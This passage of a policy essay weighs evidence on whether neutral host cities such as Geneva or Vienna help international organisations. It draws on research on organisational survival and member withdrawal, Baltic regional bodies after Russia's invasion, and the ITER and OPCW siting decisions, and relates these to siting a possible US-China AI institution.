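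Julia Gray's work comes closer to addressing whether an organisation is useful. Gray studied international economic organisations since 1950 and found that only about half were functioning. The rest were dead or were "zombies", which still had offices and meetings but made little progress towards their goals. Organisations did better when their secretariats had more freedom to act and were in cities where good staff wanted to live. The 2020 essay *Life, Death, Inertia, Change* adds that recent setbacks look less unusual if inertia is one of the normal ways organisations respond to a crisis.

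The finding about cities may matter for neutral hosts. Geneva, Vienna and Singapore are all safe, rich and well connected, with good schools, so an organisation could do well there because it can recruit good people. Observers might then wrongly attribute its success to the host's neutrality. Paris and The Hague can offer much the same advantages, though neither is in a neutral state.

International organisations usually survive a member's withdrawal. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas report in *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* that one in six withdrawals is followed by the organisation's death. The remaining members can usually adapt after one country leaves, but several departures can take away too much money and leadership. In earlier work on about 200 withdrawals from 493 organisations since 1945, the same researchers linked departures mainly to geopolitics, such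 as growing differences between members, and not to nationalism. An institution built to connect the United States and China is more fragile than these averages suggest, because it could lose its purpose if either country left, even if the institution itself survived.

None of these studies appears to measure whether the host was neutral, so they can't show that neutrality is useless. They do identify other factors that seem to matter, which any future study of neutral hosts would have to account for.

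### Why the seat is hard to judge

Governments don't choose host cities at random. The worry about the Cold War cases, that the most contentious organisations went to neutral cities, applies here too. But governments may also choose a neutral city when both sides badly want an organisation to succeed, which would make neutral hosts look better than they are. Founders don't choose decision rules at random either. *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations*, published in The Loop, summarises a study of founding treaties which found that vetoes and exit clauses were more common where the founders differed greatly in power, and that treaties tended to include one or the other.

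A better test would be an organisation that stayed in place while its host's status changed, and Finland and Sweden each host one. The commission that protects the Baltic Sea environment is based in Helsinki. Its other members stopped holding formal meetings with Russia soon after the invasion, when Finland was still outside NATO, and Russia remained a party to the commission's treaty after Finland joined. The Council of the Baltic Sea States, based in Stockholm, suspended Russia in March 2022. Russia announced that May that it was leaving, almost two years before Sweden joined NATO.

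The ruptures thus came before the hosts joined NATO. Two regional bodies are a small sample, and the timing is less clear than it looks because Sweden applied to NATO in the same week that Russia left the council. But the war seems to explain the ruptures much better than the hosts' alignment does.

In the Cold War, a neutral seat mattered most when rivals were setting up an organisation, and ITER gives that idea mixed support. The project grew out of a 1985 summit between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev in neutral Geneva. But when the members chose a site for the reactor twenty years later, the finalists were France and Japan, both American allies, and Russia and China supported France rather than insisting on a neutral host.

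The founders of the OPCW could have chosen a neutral seat, since Vienna and Geneva both competed to host it. They chose The Hague in the early 1990s, when the Cold War had just ended and a NATO host worried Moscow less than it would today. The United States and China would be choosing a site for an AI facility under much greater suspicion, and an offer from a neutral host might persuade them to sign. After that, they would gain more from good rules for budgets and staff than from another promise of neutrality by the host.
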